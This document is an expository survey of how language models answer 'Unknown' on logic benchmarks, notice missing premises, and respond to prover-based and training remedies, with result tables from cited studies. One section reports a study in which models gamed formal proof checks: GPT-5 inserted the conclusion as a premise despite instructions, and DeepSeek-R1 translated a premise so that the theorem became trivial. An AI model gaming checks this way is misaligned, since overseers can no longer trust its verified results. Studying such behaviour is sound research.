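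So models don't always stop guessing when given the chance. The difference probably arises because a True, False or Unknown question is about what the premises prove, so "Unknown" seems to fit when a model fails to find a proof. In a multiple-choice question, the task is to pick the best option, which a model can do without a proof.

### Difficulty, training and size

The share of Unknown answers on FLD rose with the number of steps in the proof, as we would expect if models fail to find long proofs. But the share could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps. This second result fits Ling and colleagues' account better, though FLD's strange sentences may make short proofs hard to find too.

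To see where in a model the effect arises, they used three versions of Olmo-3-7B, whose weights are public. A language model processes text in layers, and they converted the state of each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Adding the Unknown option made the word "Unknown" more probable mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. The increase was largest in the version trained on example conversations (instruction tuning), smaller in the version trained only to predict text, and tiny in the version trained with reinforcement learning directly after text prediction.

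Ling and colleagues interpret this as a late override of a correct answer. However, only one of the two prompts mentioned "UNKNOWN" and explained when to choose it, so that prompt should make the word more probable whatever answer the model has computed. The probe didn't test whether the middle layers contained the correct label, and Ling and colleagues say such a test is the natural next step.

The evidence about training is stronger. In the two smaller sizes of Google's Gemma 4, instruction tuning made the models more accurate but also more likely to answer Unknown when the premises settled the answer. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra Unknown answers. In the two larger sizes, instruction tuning still improved accuracy but added almost no extra Unknown answers.

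Ling and colleagues suggest that models make this error because of their training examples. Some reward a model for declining a question nobody could answer, and others for declining one that was too hard for it. Both kinds of example end with the same words, so the model has no way to learn the difference.

### "It doesn't follow" and "I found no proof"

"Unknown" is supposed to mean that the premises entail neither the statement nor its negation. A model can also use it to mean that it found no proof either way, which can be true even when the premises settle the answer. For example, a hurried reader could miss the proof that Rock has wings.

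Theorem provers distinguish between showing that a conclusion doesn't follow and failing to find a proof. Sutcliffe (2008), in *The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software*, describes a standard vocabulary for their results. In TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, the published list of these terms, "CounterSatisfiable" means that the prover has established that the conclusion doesn't follow. "Timeout" means that it ran out of time, and "GaveUp" means that it stopped because its method can't find every proof. For the Dickinson item, a prover could report "CounterSatisfiable" for both the conclusion and its negation, which would justify the label Unknown, whereas two "Timeout" results would not.

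A language model may answer "Unknown" because the premises leave the question open or because it failed to connect them. A doctor who gets that answer about a patient's allergy should ask the patient if the record doesn't settle the question, but should reread the record if the model just failed to connect two entries. Scores don't distinguish these cases either, because a model that gives up on an item whose correct answer is "Unknown" gets full credit.

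Asking a model why it answered "Unknown" doesn't seem to help. Ling and colleagues asked models whether the item was too difficult or the information was insufficient. The models chose insufficient information in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although the premises settled every one of these items. A model that stops at "no fact states this" apparently mistakes its failed search for missing information in the premises.

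Huang and colleagues call the two meanings "genuine" and "epistemic" Unknown. Their prompt ruled out the epistemic meaning, but without written reasoning GPT-5.2 still answered Unknown on 56 of the 135 settled FOLIO items, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 98. Follow-up questions then asked the models to reconsider and, if necessary, to say whether the premises entail the conclusion, yes or no. Afterwards, the answer was still Unknown on 49 settled items for GPT-5.2 and 72 for Claude. Unlike Ling and colleagues' rerun, these questions let a model say "no" about both the conclusion and its negation, so it never had to guess. Most of the Unknown answers remained, which suggests that the models hadn't found a proof.

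### Why False items get the answer Unknown

If Unknown often means "I found no proof", it should be most common where proofs are hardest to find. On QMFOL, those are the False items. Zheng and colleagues published these rates of Unknown answers, in percent:

| Model | True items answered Unknown | False items answered Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 22.7 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9 | 30.0 |
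| Qwen3-32B | 22.2 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 12.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Every model answered Unknown more often on False items than on True ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' tendency to reason forward from the premises. A model that reaches the conclusion this way answers True. Otherwise it should try to prove the negation, but it often makes only a few scattered checks for a contradiction before answering Unknown.

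Forward reasoning fails in the bakery example because the only fact is that the loaf is round, and the rule about Monday applies to loaves that are both round and dark. To refute "It is dark, and it is neither salted nor seeded", a solver has to suppose that the loaf is dark. Then it was baked on Monday, so it is salted or seeded, which contradicts the rest of the conclusion. The True item, "If it is dark, it is salted or seeded", needs the same two rules, but the word "if" prompts the solver to suppose that the loaf is dark. The wording of the conclusions may therefore explain part of the difference between the labels.

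GPT-5.4 with high reasoning made this mistake on the item about animals that build nests. The conclusion is that some animal builds nests, has no stripes and has webbed feet. GPT-5.4 answered Unknown because the premises "never say that no animal can have those properties". No single premise states this, but the premises together entail it. DeepSeek-V3.2, even with reasoning off, worked out that an animal with webbed feet and no stripes can't build nests, and answered False.

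False items aren't harder on every test. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen-8B did best on the False items in ProofWriter. This fits the explanation, because a ProofWriter item is False only if applying the rules forward produces the opposite statement. A model that derives "Dave is blue" can reject "Dave is not blue" without supposing anything.

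Forward reasoning can also miss the proof of a True item. *LAMBADA* (2022) describes an older forward-reasoning method that sometimes answered Unknown for this reason. On such items it tended to repeat facts it had already derived instead of deriving new ones, and each fact it added gave it more combinations to search.

Making a system try separately to prove a conclusion and its negation tests the explanation directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one, HexLogicAgent, in *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning*. Without the attempt to prove the negation, its average accuracy on five tests fell by 11.4 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 6.9 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. On FOLIO, DeepSeek's score fell from 87.7% to 62.3%. But DeepSeek scored 79.9% there just by writing out its reasoning, so removing the attempt probably disrupted the rest of the system too, and the drop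 overstates how much the attempt itself contributes.

Looking for a refutation also doesn't guarantee finding one. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 64.4% of the complete system's errors were still Unknown answers to items that the premises settled, and more of those items were True than False.

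## Do models notice a missing premise when "Unknown" is not offered?

Listing Unknown as a possible answer hints that a premise may be missing. People rarely give that hint when they ask questions. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how many 60-centimeter square tiles are needed for a living room 6 meters long. The question doesn't give the room's width, so it doesn't support any particular number. In tests without this hint, models often give a number anyway, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that something is missing.

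### Word problems with a number removed

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing-premise problem as one that no longer has exactly one valid answer because a premise was deleted. They took school math problems containing two or three numbers from GSM8K and deleted one number at random from each. People then discarded the problems that were still solvable, which left 582. In one original problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 meters each, 3 times a week. If any one of these numbers is missing, his weekly distance can't be determined.

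The table shows how often some of the models pointed out the gap, and the average length of their replies in tokens:

| Model | Pointed out the gap (%) | Length, number missing | Length, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5 | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 202 | 212 |
| o1 | 55.7 | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7 | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5 | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The last three are reasoning models, and they wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

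Models did much better when the gap was obvious. In another set, a story about Paco's cookies ends with the question "How many pencils does she have?" GPT-4o objected to 96.3% of these mismatched questions and DeepSeek-R1 to 84.3%. On competition problems with a premise removed, no model objected to more than 38.5%.

All these models are now obsolete, but it is still an open question whether training a model to reason makes it worse at noticing missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One category, "underspecified context", covers questions that could be answered if the text gave more details. The researchers created some of these by taking math and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

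They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models these were trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, and abstention also fell on the math and science sets. Letting one of the reasoning models, s1.1, think for longer improved its answers to problems with no missing premise, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the model Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. Training on example replies improved abstention for most kinds of unanswerable question but reduced it for underspecified contexts, perhaps because few of the examples had missing details. Abstention then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and gave no reward for saying that a problem has no answer.

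Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and other results suggest the opposite. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models math problems with contradictory premises or mistaken steps. Three sizes of Qwen3 reported these flaws 6 to 11 points more often with reasoning on than off. But DeepSeek-R1 reported half as many as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. The effect of reasoning seems to depend on how developers train the model.

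On QMFOL, where Unknown is always an option, reasoning made models better at Unknown items. One possible reason for the difference is that a model given a list of labels can use the extra reasoning to choose between them, while a model given only a word problem is more likely to keep looking for a number.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each step of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for doubt that the problem was solvable. R1 expressed doubt on 95.5% of the GSM8K problems with a missing number, on average at about the second step, but its final reply pointed out the missing number on only 16.5%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so.

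Passing doubt is a generous measure of noticing. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, counted only reasoning that explicitly recognized a missing or ambiguous condition. The table divides the replies of Qwen3-30B-Thinking to unanswerable questions into three groups, in percent, calculated from the published rates:

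| Version | Didn't notice, answered | Noticed, answered anyway | Noticed and declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 |
| Told to check for missing information first | 27.2 | 7.0 | 65.8 |
| Trained to judge first | 27.1 | 0.5 | 72.4 |

The original model noticed the missing premise about half the time, but still answered in most of those cases. Instructing it to check for missing premises first tripled the share of questions it declined to answer. The instruction also asked for short answers, which may have helped by leaving less room for reasoning that led to an unsupported number.

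For the last row, Gu and colleagues trained the model to begin by stating whether the question was answerable, and to stop there if it wasn't. The trained model noticed no more gaps than the instructed one, but when it noticed one, it almost never went on to answer. A second model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also improved at noticing gaps, from 45.3% to 88.7%.

Both remedies reduced accuracy on complete problems. Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 97.5% to 94.0% with the instruction and to 93.4% with the training.

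Models also object less often when they have something to calculate with. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, used problems that lacked a fact and added an unsupported statement to the question. In one, Jones has 14 items to sell but the problem gives no price. The model replied that there was no financial information when the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", but answered $42 without comment when it began by stating that Jones sells each item for $3. Four small open models, including two from Google's Gemma 4 family, objected to the usable statements 8 to 30 points less often than to the useless ones.

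Answering $42 isn't necessarily a mistake, because the question gives the price as a premise. Madiraju agrees, but points out that the habit of accepting a stated price matters more when the price comes from a retrieved document or another program. A model has less reason to accept a stray number in a search result than a person's instruction to "suppose each costs $3".

These small models objected to the useless statements 67% to 92% of the time, more often than GPT-4o objected to Fan and colleagues' problems. A missing price is easy to notice when the question asks for a total in dollars, so the higher rates aren't good evidence of progress.

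### Asking, answering conditionally or declining

A useful reply to the tile question could do more than decline to give a number. The Missing-Premise Benchmark, which *Ask, Condition or Abstain* introduced in August 2026, scores five kinds of reply. The examples here are for the tile question:

| Reply | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | "You need 100 tiles." | 0 |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming the room is square, you need 100 tiles." | 25 |
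| Declining | "There isn't enough information." | 50 |
| Conditional answer | "You need 10 tiles for every 60 centimeters of width." | 75 |
| Asking | "How wide is the room?" | 100 |

The last three count as acceptable. For the Dickinson item, a conditional answer would be "If Westminster School is in the United Kingdom, then yes; if not, then no." The premises support both halves of this answer, even though they don't establish where the school is. In general, for premises P, a missing premise M and a conclusion C,

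P ∪ {M} ⊨ C exactly when P ⊨ (M → C).

So whenever the conclusion would follow from the text plus some fact, the text alone entails "if that fact holds, then the conclusion does." The label "Unknown" is correct but leaves the reader to work out what is missing. From the conditional answer, the reader learns which fact to look up and what it would settle. The conditional answer also avoids the dispute over well-known facts, because an ordinary reader can apply what she knows about the school, while a strict reader can see that the fact isn't in the text.

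Some conditional answers, such as "If Joey is a wild turkey, then yes," are useless, so declining or asking is better in those cases. Asking works well when the user can supply the missing fact, such as by measuring the width of a living room, but not when the model is writing a report that someone will read next week. The benchmark's fixed ranking does not account for these differences.

### What the benchmark's 274 problems test

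To make an item, a program maps the steps from a complete problem's conditions to its answer and damages a condition that the answer needs. A language model then rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally, and three experts check it. The benchmark's 274 items cover six kinds of damage:

- **Removing a relation.** Rekha sits "with" two other girls instead of between them, and the question asks who is in the middle.
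- **Making a relation vague.** A man introduced as "his wife's father's son" becomes part of the wife's father's extended family.
- **Removing a number.** A contest no longer states how many points each answer is worth.
- **Changing what a condition is about.** An equation contains z where it used to contain c.
- **Changing a restriction.** "Raja does not use White" now applies only when it is raining.
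- **Narrowing a condition.** A definition for all positive integers now covers only those below 10, but the question applies it to 11.

The changed equation shows a problem with the scoring. The question is how many pairs of positive integers (b, c) satisfy a condition on x² + bx + z = 0 and x² + zx + b = 0. Most people would take z for a misprint. The answer "Assuming z should be c, there are six pairs" is correct for the original problem and shows the user what to check, but it scores 25, while "I don't know" scores 50. Changing "assuming" to "if" might raise the score to 75, although the user would learn much the same thing.

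GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested, at 20.07. Qwen3-235B scored 12.32 without extended thinking and 6.75 with it, DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.20, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 4.11. A program that always declines would score 50. Since every acceptable reply scores at least 50, GPT-5 replied acceptably to at most 40% of the items and DeepSeek-R1 to at most 12%. GPT-5 also graded the replies, including its own, but human experts agreed with about 98% of its grades in a sample of GPT-5 replies.

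### Rewarding the better replies

The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning, using 120,000 damaged problems that aren't in the benchmark. About 30% of the training questions lacked a premise. For those, a model earned 1 point for asking, 0.6 for a conditional answer and 0.3 for declining, and lost 0.3 for a stated assumption and 1 for a silent guess. The table compares this method with two simpler ones by their benchmark scores:

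| Model | Rewarded only for correct answers | Also rewarded for "I don't know" | Also rewarded for asking and conditional answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.66 | 48.72 | 51.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.29 | 49.43 | 57.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.18 | 51.29 | 53.56 |

The two Qwen models had scored 22.81 and 29.20 before any reinforcement learning, so rewarding only correct answers made them much worse at handling missing premises. This agrees with what Kirichenko and colleagues found for Tülu 3.

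Most of the improvement in the last column comes from learning not to guess, since a model that always declined would score 50. The richer rewards added 2 to 8 points over rewards for "I don't know". Some of that gain arises because the training rewarded the same ranking of replies that the benchmark uses.

The richer rewards reduced accuracy on ordinary problems less than rewards for "I don't know" did. Qwen3-8B got 91.50% of complete GSM8K problems right after training with the richer rewards, 88.02% after training with rewards for "I don't know", and 93.85% after training that rewarded only correct answers. In a smaller run, raising the share of damaged training problems from 30% to 50% improved the benchmark score from 43.79 to 53.19 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 90.14% to 82.10%.

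The benchmark ends when the model asks its question, so it doesn't test whether the question helps. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) adds a simulated user who has the complete problem and can supply the missing fact. The model then has to finish the solution.

### Questions about documents that lack the answer

Models can often recall the missing fact in a question about real people and places, which they can rarely do for a missing number in an invented word problem. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that search for documents and give them to a model along with the question. It calls the documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite answer.

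One of their examples is close to the Dickinson item. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille over the weekend, which makes France "almost certain". This is an ordinary reader's standard, since a strict reader would object that Ali might live in Texas and have been on vacation.

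Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents. Many of those answers came from memory, while others were probably lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Sometimes a model combined memory with the documents. For instance, the documents named the actresses in a television series but not their roles, and the model supplied the role.

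The researchers count these answers as successes because they want models to combine documents with prior knowledge, although a strict reader would call the answers unsupported.

Supplying documents also made the models decline less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable, since many documents contained the answer. But when the documents didn't contain it, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

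Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, altered questions and documents so that the answer was missing, ambiguous or flawed in one of four other ways. Their prompt listed a refusal code for each flaw, which warned the models that a flaw might be present. The best model on single-document cases, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused with the right code 73.0% of the time. The best score on cases with several documents was 47.4%, by DeepSeek-R1.

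These scores understate how often models detected a problem, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as an error. GPT-4o refused all but 4.3% of the flawed single-document cases, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. The models in Ling and colleagues' experiments similarly overused Unknown once it was an option.

### Does a good score on Unknown items carry over?

Apparently nobody has given the same models both a True, False or Unknown test and a set of problems with missing premises and no warning. QMFOL and the Missing-Premise Benchmark don't have a single tested model in common. The nearest evidence comes from studies that gave models the same problems with and without a hint that something might be wrong:

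| Study | Models | Reported the flaw without a hint (%) | With a hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Qin and colleagues, missing premises | 5 | 21–34 | 49–56 |
| Gu and colleagues, missing information | 2 | 19–21 | 53–66 |
| Li and colleagues, contradictions and errors | 15 | 4–41 | 54–78 |
| *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, unanswerable math problems | 1 | at most 18 | 74 |

The last row is for Qwen3-8B after training that rewarded only correct answers, and its hint offered the option of replying "I don't know". The figure without a hint is an upper limit calculated from the model's score of 8.84, as GPT-5's 40% was. In the first row, only replies that asked a question counted, so a model that only said a premise was missing may have gotten no credit.

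A hint therefore makes a large difference, and scores on tests that list Unknown probably overstate how often a model notices a gap unprompted. The models that do best with a hint may not be the best without one. In Li and colleagues' results, the correlation between the two rates across the 15 models is about 0.1. OpenAI's o4-mini had the second-highest rate with a hint, 74.2%, and the lowest without one, 4.0%. But those problems had contradictions and errors rather than missing premises. On missing premises, Huang, Qin and colleagues found that Grok 3 mini asked for information most often and DeepSeek-R1 least often with either prompt, though five models are too few to establish a pattern.

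A good score on Unknown items shows that a model can recognize a missing premise when the question raises the possibility, but it is weak evidence that the model will mention one when a user simply asks for an answer. GPT-5 is probably the strongest model tested without such a warning, and its successors may well do better.

This would be easy to test directly with existing items. An experimenter could give a model the rules about the round, dark loaf and ask "Is it seeded?", once with the three labels listed and once without them. Using the same items both times would show whether the difference comes from the labels or from the arithmetic in word problems. The set should also include loaves for which the rules do determine the answer, to catch a model that asks for more information every time.

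## What makes models keep to the premises?

A remedy should be judged by how often the model gives a definite answer when a premise is missing and how often it answers "Unknown" when the text settles the question. The sum of these two error rates gives a rough check. If a remedy leaves the sum unchanged, it has only made the model more or less cautious. A sum near 100% is no better than the model would get by answering "Unknown" at random.

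### Changing the instruction

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, gave seven small models the same items under four different instructions. Some premises are like "The carpenter was building a gazebo." This leaves open whether he finished, so the right answer to "The carpenter built a gazebo" is Unknown. Other premises are like "The athletes were running on the track", which does entail that they ran. The table shows the average share of wrong answers for 100 items of each kind, in percent:

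| Instruction | "Was building" (correct: Unknown) | "Was running" (correct: True) |
|---|---|---|
| Be a strict logician, assume nothing | 91 | 1 |
| Definitions of the two kinds of verb | 65 | 6 |
| Reason step by step | 33 | 40 |
| First imagine three interruptions | 20 | 78 |

Telling the models not to make assumptions was not enough, since most of them still answered True to nearly everything. Telling them to imagine interruptions stopped this, but they then answered as if the athletes might not have run, and the error rates on the two kinds of item still add up to about 99%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 2% to 97% correct on items where True was wrong, and from 98% to zero on items where True was right. Average accuracy does not show this reversal, because it was 54% with the strict instruction and 51% with the imagined interruptions.

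The definitions worked best, with a total of about 71%, though Mistral-7B still got only 6% of the "building" items right. Model size also mattered. Qwen2.5-32B got 91% of the "building" items right and at least 83% of the "running" ones, so the trade-off may be much smaller in today's far larger models.

Earlier results fit this pattern. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether statements were true barely changed its answers, while explaining when a list counts as complete greatly reduced unjustified denials. An instruction seems to help more when it explains how to tell the cases apart than when it asks the model to be careful. General instructions that discourage answering Unknown are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues found that they didn't consistently make the answer rarer and sometimes caused errors on items where it was correct.

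*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* describes a similar experiment in which only one sentence of the prompt changes.

One version of that sentence in the 2025 paper is "Focus on whether the premise leaves the hypothesis underdetermined." An instruction like this points to the Unknown label, so it could easily make that answer more common on every kind of item.

Solved examples with explanations made four models less inclined to accept conclusions they already believed, but Cheng and colleagues report that the same examples also made all four worse at distinguishing entailed Levy/Holt sentence pairs from the rest. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 66.9 to 62.4.

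### Letting a prover decide

A different approach is to let the model translate the text and leave the inference to a program. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model writes the problem in a formal language, a solver works out the answer, and an interpreter puts the answer back into words. The reasoning is sound as long as the translation is correct.

In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the model translates each problem into first-order logic ten times, the prover Prover9 labels each translation, and the most common label becomes the answer. If no translation of the Dickinson item includes Westminster School's location, the prover can't return True, regardless of what the model has learned about London.

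The prover is equally unable to use facts that nobody would dispute. One FOLIO item has the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. The conclusion is that Harry gains knowledge. GPT-4 translated the premises as:

1. ∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y)) → Gains(x, knowledge))
2. Reads(harry, walden)

Prover9 returned Uncertain. Olausson and colleagues point out that the translation lacks Person(harry), which the text never states. The translation also lacks Book(walden), even though the text states it, so adding the obvious fact that Harry is a person would not have been enough.

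Other translations lose information because of the symbols chosen. GPT-4 turned the statement that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician into the single property NaziGermanPolitician, so the prover couldn't derive that he was German.

On 182 FOLIO items, LINC with GPT-4 was about as accurate as GPT-4 reasoning in words, but it made different errors. These approximate rates follow from the published percentages:

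| Method | Accuracy | Unsupported answers | Unwarranted Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 75.3% | 24% | 21% |
| GPT-4 with LINC | 72.5% | 5% | 36% |

When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for written reasoning. When GPT-4 reasoned in words on the platypus item, it found "no evidence" that platypuses are reptiles and wrongly concluded that the statement was false. In another item, students with an F1 visa must apply for a certain permit to work, and Mike must apply for it. GPT-4 inferred that Mike has an F1 visa, which doesn't follow, because people without that visa might also have to apply.

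The two methods failed on only 21 of the same items, and Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those ambiguous or faulty. Comparing the methods' answers could therefore be a good way to find items that need checking.

LINC did much better on ProofWriter, where GPT-4's accuracy reached 98.3%, 26 points higher than with written reasoning. ProofWriter's short, regular sentences are easy to translate. FOLIO's sentences are closer to what people write, so results on FOLIO are a better guide to ordinary documents.

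### How an outside fact gets into the formulas

A prover treats every formula it receives as a premise, so outside facts can still enter through the translation. If the translator adds LocatedIn(westminster, uk) to the real premises of the Dickinson item, the prover will return True with a valid proof.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for such additions by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models wrote formulas and proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They tried 203 FOLIO items three times each, including 207 attempts at Unknown items.

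When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, it rarely gave an answer that the premises didn't support. GPT-5 did so 13 times and DeepSeek-R1 12 times, about 6% each. GPT-5's rate of unwarranted "Unknown" answers works out to roughly 17%, about half the rate for LINC with GPT-4, though the item sets differ slightly.

Splitting the work into two steps increased unsupported answers to 90 for GPT-5 (43% of attempts) and 55 for DeepSeek-R1 (27%). The model first wrote the formulas, then received them with the original text and an instruction to complete the proof without changing the premises. The second prompt allowed the answer Uncertain, but its request for a proof probably encouraged the models to produce one.

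GPT-5 often added premises despite the instruction. Kim and colleagues classified 105 cases across FOLIO and a second test. In 59, GPT-5 added the conclusion as a premise, and in 17 it added world knowledge. Most of the other additions were inventions or contradictions. A program can catch every added premise by comparing the premises before and after the proof.

DeepSeek-R1 made its errors earlier, where that comparison can't detect them. In one item, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A careful proof needs a rule connecting medals won in a place with medals won at the games held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, after writing that this "would make the theorem trivial". The checker therefore found no error. FOLIO's label is True, so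 the score didn't reveal the mistake either.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that language models scored higher than a solver on legal questions, but by relying on assumptions that the text didn't support. The solver often answered Neutral because those assumptions were missing. Yet when a model translated one legal premise, it also added permissions, return obligations and other terms that the premise didn't contain.

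### Provers and ordinary language

A system that keeps strictly to the premises misses many of the expected answers when a task expects readers to use what they know. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested first-order logic translations on three datasets of this kind. With GPT-4o's translations, a prover recovered only 1.1% to 2.9% of the expected answers.

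One of their examples has the premises "Eruption produces ash clouds" and "Ash blocks sunlight", and the conclusion that eruptions block sunlight. A translator may write the first premise as produce(eruption, ash_cloud) and use the unrelated symbol "ash" in the second. The prover then cannot connect the two premises. Lee and colleagues trained a small translator by rewarding formulas that led the prover to the expected answer, but it still recovered only 4.3% to 7.4%. This reward could also teach a translator to add whatever the proof lacks.

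Adding world knowledge as extra formulas doesn't necessarily help. In *In the Mood for Inference*, Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025) had Zephyr, a small open model, write such formulas before they ran the theorem prover Prover9. On sentence pairs about word meaning, the prover's recall on entailed pairs rose from 1.5% to 65.3%, but its recall on the other pairs fell from 100% to 34.8%. The two error rates added up to almost 100% both with and without the extra formulas, so the formulas led the prover to label more pairs as entailed without helping it tell the pairs apart.

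Noble and colleagues also warn that a high score on neutral pairs may only mean that the formulas failed to connect. OpenIKLR, the gap-filling system described earlier, checks whether the premises it adds are true, but its answers still depend on facts outside the text.

Syllogisms are easier to translate because their sentences have only a few forms. SemEval-2026 Task 11 asked systems to judge whether syllogisms are valid, and its score rewarded systems that were accurate and little influenced by believability (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that a model with only 4 billion parameters reasoned poorly and was strongly influenced by content, but was useful for translating syllogisms for a prover. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reduced the influence of content by extracting each argument's structure and judging it with fixed rules.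 Neither result is much evidence about Unknown answers, because the task allowed only "valid" or "invalid".

### Asking about the negation too

Huang and colleagues try to reduce unwarranted Unknowns without a prover or any training. Their method turns the negation check described earlier into a way of choosing the answer:

1. Ask for the label of the conclusion and, separately, of its negation. If one is True and the other False, accept them.
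2. If either label is Unknown, ask about that statement again. A model that still answers Unknown must name the missing premise.
3. If only one label is still Unknown, work it out from the other.
4. If both are still Unknown, ask whether the premises entail the conclusion, yes or no, and then ask the same about the negation. One "yes" and one "no" settle the answer. Otherwise it stays Unknown.
5. If the labels are both True or both False, ask the model to choose between the two consistent possibilities.

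In the bakery example, a model may fail to see that the premises rule out "It is dark, and it is neither salted nor seeded." The negation is "If it is dark, it is salted or seeded", which is easier to prove. If the model labels that True, the original conclusion must be False. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off did far better on QMFOL's True items than on its False ones, so it might gain a lot from this step. Huang and colleagues tested only FOLIO's formulas:

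| Model | Method | Accuracy | Unsupported answers (of 69) | Unwarranted Unknowns (of 135) | Calls per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One question | 63.7% | 8 | 56 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | With negation | 68.1% | 8 | 49 | 4.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One question | 42.2% | 13 | 98 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With negation | 49.0% | 21 | 72 | 4.91 |

GPT-5.2 improved on one error without getting worse on the other. Claude also improved on one error, but it gave more unsupported answers. It gave 34 more definite answers than before and only 22 more correct ones. The sum of its two error rates still fell, from about 91% to 84%.

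The method uses the most calls when Unknown is correct, because a model that keeps giving the right answer goes through all six. With each model, over half of the items used all six calls. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the method with a majority vote over the same number of calls, so some of the gain might come from asking more often. However, an earlier version with three calls per item didn't improve GPT-5.2's accuracy on 500 other FOLIO items, which suggests that extra calls alone aren't enough.

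The method does not stop a model from using outside knowledge. If the model adds the premise that Westminster School is in the United Kingdom, it will label the Dickinson conclusion True and its negation False. These answers are consistent, so the method accepts them after two calls.

### Training with swapped names

Cheng and colleagues trained models on examples where remembered facts don't help. A program collected pairs of expressions from news reports where one implies the other, such as "was assassinated in" and "died in", and filled in random names of the right type. One item has the premise that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London and the conclusion that he died in London. The conclusion follows, though both statements are false. The training set had 5,500 items where the conclusion follows from the premise and 5,500 where it doesn't.

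The table shows results before and after training. The first column is the gap in "entailed" answers between conclusions a model already believed and other conclusions, when the premise was random. The other columns measure how well the model separates entailed pairs from the rest, where higher is better:

| Model | Gap for believed conclusions | Original names | Common names swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
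| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 → 7.6 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 61.0 → 68.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 → 13.0 | 69.8 → 72.8 | 60.0 → 72.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 → 6.0 | 66.9 → 73.7 | 59.1 → 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 → 8.3 | 77.4 → 77.5 | 69.6 → 76.7 |

The last two columns don't depend on how readily a model says "entailed", so the training did more than make the models cautious. The improvement was largest with swapped names, where memory is most misleading.

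On SNLI, a separate collection of sentence pairs that mostly lacks famous names, scores rose or fell by less than a point. Cheng and colleagues tested only inference, so we don't know whether the trained models became worse at using knowledge when it is wanted. The training had only two labels, so it couldn't teach the difference between False and Unknown.

### Training on invented facts

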